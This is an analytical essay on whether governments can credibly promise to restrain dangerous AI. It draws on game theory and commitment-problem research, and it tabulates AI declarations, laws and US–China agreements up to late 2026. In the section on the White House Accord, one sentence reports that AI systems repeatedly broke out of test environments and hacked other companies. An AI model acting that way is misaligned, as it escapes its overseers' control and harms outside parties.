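# Can governments credibly commit to restraining dangerous AI? How to judge a state's promise, and what democracies can bind themselves to

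## What makes a government's commitment credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect its maker to keep when the time comes. Economists and political scientists have worked on the idea since the 1950s, mainly to understand bargaining, monetary policy, arms races and the outbreak of wars. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because campaigners, researchers and some legislators want governments to promise limits on the most dangerous AI development. Even a sincere promise achieves little if rival states and companies expect the limit to fail, because the states will keep building and the companies will keep investing.

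### Credible and sincere

A commitment's credibility depends on what outsiders can expect the government, or its successor, to want to do and be able to do later, while its sincerity depends only on what the government intends today. A president may sincerely pledge to pause AI development, then leave office two years later with nothing to hold the next president to the pledge. Conversely, outsiders may have good reason to trust a government that very much wants to race ahead, if foreign inspectors are stationed in its data centres and would report the first forbidden training run.

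*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, calls a commitment credible if adversaries believe the state will uphold it. The paper notes that game theorists also require this belief to rest on the fact that keeping the promise will be the rational choice when the time comes. The stricter test is more useful for judging a promise from outside, because rivals sometimes believe things for bad reasons.

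### Why fewer options can be an advantage

A government can often do better by limiting its own freedom of action. The American economist Thomas Schelling showed why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I will not go higher" does nothing, because the seller knows that the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him. His claim that he will not go higher is now true, and the seller can see that.

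Schelling also saw that the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. Bets with many people would make that expensive. A government's promise is likewise weaker when a single counterpart can easily waive it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to Schelling's Nobel prize, gives the military example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat. The paper adds that commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions.

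Schelling's reasoning about the buyer also applies to a government that promises to restrain AI, even though the buyer binds himself to pressure an opponent and the government wants to reassure its opponents. In both cases, the other side judges the commitment by what the speaker could still do. Another of Schelling's examples was the American executive, which negotiates from a firmer position when a law limits what it may concede and Congress will not meet in time to change that law. He also thought that democracies and totalitarian states would differ in how far public opinion could bind them. Political scientists later developed this idea under the name of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly going back on a commitment.

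Binding commitments carry risks. Schelling warned that two sides that commit to incompatible positions end in stalemate. A government that has made a restraint irreversible also cannot change course if the restraint turns out to be a mistake.

### Plans that stop being the best plan

People may disbelieve a government's promises even when it has no opponent, because a plan that is best when the government announces it may no longer be best when the government has to carry it out. This problem is called time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which brought the problem into economic policy, illustrated it with the example of a flood plain.

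Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain. The government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there, and if people believed it, they would stay away. But people also know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the better policy, whatever the government said earlier. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Everyone acts sensibly at each step, but the result is worse than if the government had been able to bind itself at the start.

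Kydland and Prescott argued that the problem arises because no mechanism makes later policymakers count the effect of their choices on what people expected, and therefore did, earlier. They ruled out short-sightedness as the cause, since the policymaker in their model takes the whole future into account at every date.

The flood-plain problem can also arise with AI. Suppose a government says that it will never license AI systems above some level of capability. A company that doubts this builds a data centre, hires staff and trains a system above the limit. By the time it applies for a licence, refusal would leave buildings idle, eliminate jobs and keep a useful product off the market, and the official who has to refuse may not be the one who made the promise. A law against building on the flood plain avoids this problem because it takes effect before there are any houses to protect. Similarly,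 a limit on an early step, such as very large training runs, is probably easier to keep than a promise to turn away finished systems.

A rule of this kind need not be rigid. It can refuse flood relief in all circumstances, or it can set in advance which response applies in which circumstances. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, draws this distinction. For AI, a conditional rule could allow the limit to rise as safety research advances, but this would give a later government room to argue that the condition has been met.

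### Two states that can race or restrain

Usually no court can enforce a promise between states. Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold because each side wants future agreements and would lose them by cheating now. Game theorists later formalized this in the theory of repeated games, and a simple repeated game shows what a promise of AI restraint depends on.

Two states decide each year whether to restrain their AI development or to race. T is the yearly payoff to a state that races while the other restrains, R is the payoff to each when both restrain, and P is the payoff to each when both race. A state that restrains alone does worst. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P, so each state would most like to race alone, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a single year, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

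Now let the game go on indefinitely, and let each state follow a simple policy: restrain as long as the other does, and after any breach race for good. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A state that keeps restraining gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A state that breaks the deal gets T once and P ever after:

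T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good when R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

In an illustrative case, a state gets 20 in the period when it breaches (T), 6 in each period of mutual restraint (R) and 2 in each period of a race (P). The promise can hold only if δ, the weight the state gives the next period relative to the current one, is at least 14/18, or about 0.78. With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 60 and a breach 38, so the promise can hold. With δ = 0.7, restraint is worth 20 and a breach about 24.7. No promise of permanent restraint is then believable, because a permanent race is already the harshest punishment possible in the game.

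The discount factor reflects both a state's patience and the chance that the deal survives. A deal may collapse for reasons unrelated to either side's choice, such as a coup or an unrelated war, after which both states race. The yearly chance of this, the deal's hazard rate, lowers the effective discount factor. A state that weights next year at 0.95 and expects a hazard rate of h has an effective δ of 0.95 × (1−h). In the example, restraint fails once h passes about 18% a year, so it can be rational for a state to break a promise just because it expects others to.

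The threshold also depends on how dangerous the states believe a race would be. If both come to think that racing together risks catastrophe, so that P is −10 instead of 2, the threshold drops to about 0.47. Much of the dispute over whether AI restraint is feasible is about how much the winner of a race would gain (T) and how bad the race would be for everyone in it (P).

The condition rests on the strong assumptions that the payoffs stay the same every year, that each state acts as a single decision-maker, and that each sees a breach within a year and responds at once. Slower detection would give the cheater more years of receiving the payoff T. Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race, racing is still the best reply, so two governments can fail to reach a deal that both could have kept.

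Schelling suggested making such deals easier by splitting one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that neither side ever has much to gain from cheating on the current step. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences names military disarmament as a field where progress may have to be gradual for this reason, and says theorists took more than forty years to work out the formal argument.

For repetition to make a promise credible, both players must also still be there later to punish a breach, and this may well not be true for AI. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition does not help them, however much they care about the future, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate. If a lead in AI could disable a rival permanently,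 the threat of future punishment would not deter a breach.

### When the balance of power is moving

Even a less decisive lead can ruin a deal. Fearon's article is best known for describing the commitment problem, in which an agreement that both sides want fails because at least one of them will later gain by breaking it. The most relevant version here involves a state whose power is growing. The two sides could agree today on how to divide whatever is in dispute, but the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The declining state expects this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

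In Fearon's model, neither state is unusually greedy, each knows the other's aims perfectly, and those aims never change. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. Russian leaders might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but such a promise was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage and forced Austria to give way. Fearon claims only that this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it produced the First World War by itself.

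Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict and worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. To keep the peace, the side that is weak today must offer its stronger rival at least as much as the rival could win by force. Part of that offer is future concessions, which the rival can believe only up to the point where the weak side, once strong, would do better by fighting. If power shifts too far too fast, the believable part of the offer is too small to prevent war. In Powell's simplest case, with patient states, the declining state attacks when Δ(1−d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the other state's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

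Slow, small shifts in power are therefore manageable, which is one reason estimates of the speed of AI progress bear so directly on diplomacy. Fearon also notes that a rising state can have an interest in limiting the sources of its own new strength, since this may spare it an attack. A cap on AI development would be such a limit, because it would shrink the shift itself, unlike a pledge to behave well after winning.

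### A very large prize and changing aims

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make a pledge of the second sort believable. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI would make doing so easy. They mention forgoing superintelligence as an alternative strategy but do not examine it. The two difficulties they describe still apply, with some changes, to limits on development.

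They call the first the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. In their model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from exploiting its advantage, and that gain could be enormous. The repeated game gives a similar result. Raising T from 20 to 100 increases the threshold for δ from 0.78 to 0.96, and at T = 1,000 it is above 0.99. Hardly any government is that patient, or that sure of its partner. A promise to limit development is somewhat more credible, because it applies before any state has the advantage. But a state that believes one secret project would give it that advantage faces nearly the same temptation.

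The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change. Standard models of signalling give each state a fixed "type", restrained or aggressive, but real governments change personnel and the people in them change their minds. Patell and Guest calculate how small a chance of such a change can lead a rival to start a preventive conflict. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before the crucial moment, V the rival's loss if that happens, and c the rival's loss from a preventive conflict now. The rival holds off only while pV ≤ c. If V is ten times c, the rival will not hold off once p exceeds 10%, even if nobody doubts the present government's restraint. Unlike Fearon's problem, which arises even when aims stay the same, this one comes from changing aims, and democracies replace their leaders by design.

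A government may still be able to make a credible commitment despite these two difficulties. Patell and Guest find believable restraint difficult to achieve in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that one country will gain overwhelming power, but they consider that case unrealistic. Rivals may doubt that AI can provide such power, that the United States is close to building that AI, or that the United States would use it against them. Partial reassurance can then be enough to prevent a war. A promise may also only need to last until the rival has caught up.

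### What restraint would cover, and who has to believe it

Restraint can mean any binding limit on developing or deploying advanced AI. A cap might forbid training any model with more than a stated number of computing operations. A licence would let companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems currently in existence, only with official permission. A pause stops some kinds of work for a time, while a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks, would have no end date. There are different reasons to doubt these limits. A cap is easy to state, but as training methods improve, it allows more capable systems unless someone lowers the number. Licensing restrains companies only if officials are willing to refuse licences. A pause is temporary, so everyone prepares for it to end.

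Whatever form its promise takes, a government has three audiences to convince: rival states, companies and its own successors. Rival states worry that they will fall behind if they hold back. Companies may invest because they expect the government to give way, as people build on a flood plain because they expect flood protection later, and those investments can create the pressure that breaks the promise. Successors inherit the promise along with the power to undo it. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another, along with the lack of any authority above states, as reasons why bargainers cannot commit. A promise that convinces one audience may not convince another. For example, a secret understanding between two leaders might reassure both of them but leave every company investing as before.

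Anyone judging a government's promise to restrain AI can run these checks, in this order:

1. What exactly has the government promised, and is it binding?
2. How often do states keep comparable agreements?
3. Who can lawfully undo the commitment, and how quickly?
4. Would it survive a change of government?
5. Who bears the costs now, and who benefits later?
6. Could others see a violation and stop it in time?
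7. Would it survive rivalry and war?

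## Establishing what governments have promised on AI

Answering five questions is usually enough to establish what a promise to restrain AI means. Does it bind the state itself or only companies? What does it require them to do or stop doing? What legal force does it have? What triggers the duty? How long does the duty last?

A minister who declares that her country will never allow unsafe superintelligence answers none of these questions. No agency or company has to act, nobody can tell what counts as unsafe, and nothing specifies when the duty begins. A law could instead forbid companies to train any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations without a licence. Such a law binds companies, courts can enforce it, and it lasts until the legislature changes it. The duty applies once training exceeds that number of operations, known as a compute threshold. But the law may not cover the state's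 own laboratories, and nothing in it stops the legislature from repealing it next year.

### Four summits and a convention

Governments made their first joint promise on advanced AI at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The declaration's 28 signatories, by MeriTalk's count, included the United States and China, and agreed to cooperate on identifying and managing AI risks. According to Fortune (2024), critics called the summit "worthy but toothless" because it produced no near-term commitments that anyone could act on.

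The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific promise, but it came from companies, not governments. Sixteen AI developers pledged to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This is a conditional promise of restraint, but each company sets its own levels, and no government undertook to enforce them.

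In Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. A year later, the New Delhi declaration endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk found close to the Trump administration's own. The American delegation went to New Delhi to argue against international rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the speech by the delegation's leader.

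There is one treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is concerned. The treaty does not cover national defence and sets no limit on how capable an AI system may be.

### Orders and laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was legally binding, unlike the summit texts. Companies had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to proceed. Biden had first obtained voluntary pledges from the leading companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, said the White House knew at the time that they would not be enough and issued the order for that reason (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era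 model*). A president can revoke such an order without asking Congress, and President Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to undo and requires more. Providers of general-purpose models must document what their models can do, and providers of the most powerful ones must also reduce "systemic" risks, meaning serious harm to public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It is weakest on the second of the five questions, what companies must do. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the Act nor the guidance on it specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Each company therefore decides what level of risk is acceptable.

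The Act's timetable has also slipped. The duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, the same month officials could first enforce the duties on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU moved the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Although the postponement did not directly concern frontier AI, it is relevant because the legislature gave way to companies that said they were not ready, before the duties had ever applied, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example ends up building the levees.

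Labour came to power in Britain in July 2024 pledging binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. More than a year later it had still not introduced a bill, so the pledge did not yet bind anyone.

In April 2026, the only enforceable duties on frontier developers that Just Security could find in the United States were in state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both make developers disclose information about their most capable models, but neither lets officials halt a release or require particular safeguards. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but a company only has to report what it is doing to prevent one. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down.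 In September 2026, California passed the first law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

Washington has tried several times to override such laws. Congress considered a ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration published a policy framework asking Congress to pre-empt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws stand for now. But a company deciding how seriously to take them has to weigh the chance that a federal statute will override them.

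### After Mythos

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company limited access to a small group of firms that run critical infrastructure. As Just Security pointed out, no regulator had the power to require this restriction.

The administration responded with an executive order on 2 June. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the administration had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. One of the few changes shortened the time the government has to examine a model before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. The limit fell from 90 days to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an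 analysis by a lobbying firm. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), clearly answers the five questions. It binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to design a review that developers can choose to join. The trigger is a finding by the director of the National Security Agency that a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and the tests for this are classified. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

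Officials agreed the details of the review with the leading companies in August but declined to publish them. Citing people familiar with the talks, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the review covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security, with neither term clearly defined. It appeared to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot work. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, asked the White House to release the rulebook while Congress was considering legislation. Secrecy harms credibility as well as democracy, because rivals and investors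 cannot rely on a rule they have not read.

A voluntary scheme can still have force. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the review to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime", and a company that refuses to take part may fear reprisals through other powers, such as export controls. In 2026 the government briefly used these to bar foreign users from advanced American AI. The National (2026) observed in June that the White House had been quite willing to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic despite its stated belief in deregulation. But such pressure lasts only as long as officials want to apply it. The export bar also limited who could use a system and left companies free to build the next one.

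### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The signing followed a summer in which AI systems had repeatedly broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

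The Accord describes four layers of controls, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length, and assigns none of them to the government. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same thing. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

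Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he measures the Accord against that standard, starting with its verbs. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

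Martin suspects that the president's signature on this one firm promise, to meet, may also signal that prosecutors would not object if the companies cooperated on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government that month to waive antitrust rules for that purpose. If Martin is right, the Accord could make a later agreement to slow down easier to reach. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus, noticed that the Accord itself has nothing on pacing development, which several signatories had been calling for two weeks earlier.

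Martin's reading is slightly too harsh on one point. In the closing lines, the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. This is an explicit commitment, but it contains nothing an outsider could check, because the text does not define "robust internal controls" or "alignment", sets no date, and attaches no penalty. Sanger reads the Accord as going further than Biden's 2023 pledges in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their work. Under the published wording, however, they need only "partner with" an auditor or evaluator.

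Trump called the document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A moral obligation can restrain a company if breaking it publicly would hurt the company, which is the logic of audience costs. For that to work, customers, voters or the president must be able to recognise a breach and want to punish it. But a company with weak monitoring can still call its controls robust. The parties also disagreed about what had been signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

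### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise is narrow and requires little of either government, because neither military had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It has no expiry date and provides no way to check compliance.

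At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's account, and the two match in substance but differ in wording. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says its next meeting would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says it would meet "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text uses only "AI".

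That difference over a name is harmless, but the omissions matter more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry also announced a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the two sides had only agreed to sign it.

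The November meeting in Shenzhen produced even less in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" military operations at another. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle on its own would violate the first version but probably not the second. Without a written text, nobody can tell which version the two leaders accepted, or whether Xi would describe it in either way.

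The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply. He had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two statements are compatible only if the guardrails are very light or he meant them to cover something other than development.

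### The case for modest measures

War on the Rocks (2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to share information and keep in contact to avoid unintended conflict. These measures leave each side free to develop whatever AI it likes. They are not arms control, and the article argues that it makes little sense to judge them as such.

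The Cold War record partly supports this view. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. The hotline led in 1987 to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the two countries extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A modest channel thus lasted for decades, through several changes of government, and took on tasks beyond its original purpose.

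Such measures are easy to keep because they require so little. In the repeated game, a state gains almost nothing by cheating on a hotline, so even an impatient government is likely to maintain one. A working channel could also reduce the chance that an accident or a false alarm will end a later deal on restraint. Once two states routinely notify each other, a sudden stop in notifications also serves as a warning.

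War on the Rocks concedes that such arrangements are also easy to drop. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them, the Vienna Document. Diplomats may also come to treat the talks as an end in themselves. It is reasonable to conclude that the US–China channel has some value for preventing accidents but is poor evidence that either country would accept a cap.

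### China's own position on slowing down

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chinese documents describe China's position differently, but they do not propose a slowdown either.

The Chinese account of the summit, quoted in War on the Rocks, calls for joint action against the "misuse and abuse" of AI and insists that AI remain under human control. A 2021 official paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflict. On development, the current five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, with AI at the centre. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says every country has an equal right to develop AI and objects to exclusive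 groups that obstruct others from doing so. A Chinese official could cite that passage against American chip controls, and equally against a cap that preserved the American lead.

Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mainly govern what content a system may give the public, and they don't limit its abilities. The goal of keeping AI "under human control" could in principle justify a pause on systems that nobody knows how to control. But no published Chinese text contains that argument, so a foreign government should not count the phrase as a promise to slow down.

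### Pending bills, and what binds a government now

Several bills before the US Congress would replace voluntary promises with law. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) circulated a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. In the same week, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Khan (2026) calls this plan "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Trahan also co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give a civilian body the oversight that security agencies now largely hold.

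The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. Of the American proposals, it comes closest to restraint in the full sense, because it specifies what is prohibited, includes a trigger, and has no end date. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, but the bill would still need the signature of a president who opposes strict regulation. It would also bind only those within reach of American law, a gap that a draft treaty to halt superintelligence aims to close.

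Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This reverses how a licence works, because a model of doubtful safety would go on sale unless officials could prove the danger in time. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to revise that wording.

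The table applies the five questions to the promises made so far.

| Promise | Whom it binds | To do what | Legal force | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations (2023–2026) | Signatory governments, politically | Cooperate and uphold broad principles | None | None | Open-ended |
| Seoul pledges (2024) | 16 companies | Withhold models whose risks they cannot contain | None | Risk levels each company sets | Open-ended |
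| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Protect rights and democracy where AI is concerned | Treaty, once in force | AI activities, outside defence | Until a state withdraws |
| Biden's order (2023) | Large developers, federal agencies | Report large training runs and safety tests | Executive order | 10²⁶ operations | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Companies; EU and national authorities must enforce it | Document models, reduce systemic risks | Law, with fines | 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest model duties | Until amended; some duties postponed |
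| UK AI bill | Nobody yet | Regulate the most powerful models | Promise to legislate | Unknown | Unknown |
| California and New York laws | Frontier developers | Disclose risks and safeguards | State law | Developing a frontier model | Until repeal or federal override |
| US order on pre-release review (June 2026) | Federal agencies; companies may opt in | Examine models for up to 30 days | Executive order | Finding by the NSA director | Until a president revokes it |
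| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies, "morally" | Set up four layers of controls | None | Training or deploying frontier models | Open-ended |
| US–China nuclear statement (2024) | Both states, politically | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | None | A decision to use nuclear weapons | Open-ended |
| US–China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Both states, politically | Talk, and communicate about incidents | None | "Incidents", undefined | Open-ended |
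| Shenzhen understandings (November 2026) | Both states, on the American account | Keep humans in military decisions; agree guardrails | None, and unwritten | Unclear | Unstated |

Very few of these promises bind a government in law. The June order obliges American agencies to run a review, but no outsider can enforce it and the president can cancel it. The EU AI Act is stronger, because the Commission and the member states must apply it and no single member can repeal it. But it exempts AI built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, the area that worries rival states most. The Council of Europe convention creates duties between states, but none on how far AI may advance. The US–China statements concern the conduct of the two leading AI powers but have no legal force. No government has yet accepted a legally binding obligation to another state to limit how capable an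 AI system it may build or allow. Any estimate of how well such a limit would hold therefore has to start from agreements on other subjects.

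## Starting from how often states keep their agreements

A judgement about whether a state will keep a promise to restrain dangerous AI should start from a base rate, the share of similar past agreements that states kept. This is because much of what makes a new agreement look promising, such as alarmed leaders and a solemn signing, was also present at the start of agreements that later failed. The details of the promise then raise or lower the estimate.

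"Keeping an agreement" can mean three things. Compliance is doing what the agreement says. Effectiveness is the agreement changing what states would have done anyway. Durability is states remaining parties to it. A landlocked country that promised never to build an aircraft carrier would comply perfectly and never leave, but the promise would change nothing. A state can also break an agreement that still restrains it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let its parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American conversions came out closer to 36,000, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom noted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). The United States exceeded the limit by about 9%, but may still have built a smaller fleet than it would have without a treaty.

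### Whether treaties change what states do

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure how effective treaties are. It used methods from medicine to bring together the quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on the project, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier said in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only 82 of these gave their results in enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

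Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security), the team found no measurable effect in the intended direction. A few treaties were even associated with harm. Studies found more child labour after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, while the main postwar trade agreement was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

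The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, meaning a prescribed penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries also tended to do better than those negotiated in a large forum, which is mildly encouraging for a deal between the few states that lead in AI. The lack of a similar association for transparency is less encouraging, since most AI commitments so far rely on disclosure and outside review.

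But this is weak evidence about AI. Technology is not one of the six fields, and weapons agreements have no separate category. Split evenly, the 53 treaties would come to about nine per field, so the finding on security is probably based on very few agreements. The project's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), also limited the project to outcomes related to health or the social conditions that affect it. The list of outcomes is long and includes armed conflict, but a study that only counted warheads might not have qualified. The original search ended in July 2014.

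The method also has weaknesses. The protocol allowed very different outcomes, such as carbon emissions and child labour, to be pooled in one analysis. To make them comparable, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how hard it is to attribute a result to chance, not how large the effect is, so a treaty that greatly changed a few states can score below one that slightly changed many.

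More seriously, countries choose which treaties to sign. If those with the worst problems are the keenest to sign, a treaty will seem less effective than it is, and if the best-behaved sign first, it will seem more effective. The enforcement finding has the same flaw, because states may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some of the treaties may lack studies rigorous enough to show a benefit. The results are a good reason to doubt that a treaty's text alone will restrain anyone, but a weaker reason to think that adding penalties would make it work.

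### Allies in wartime

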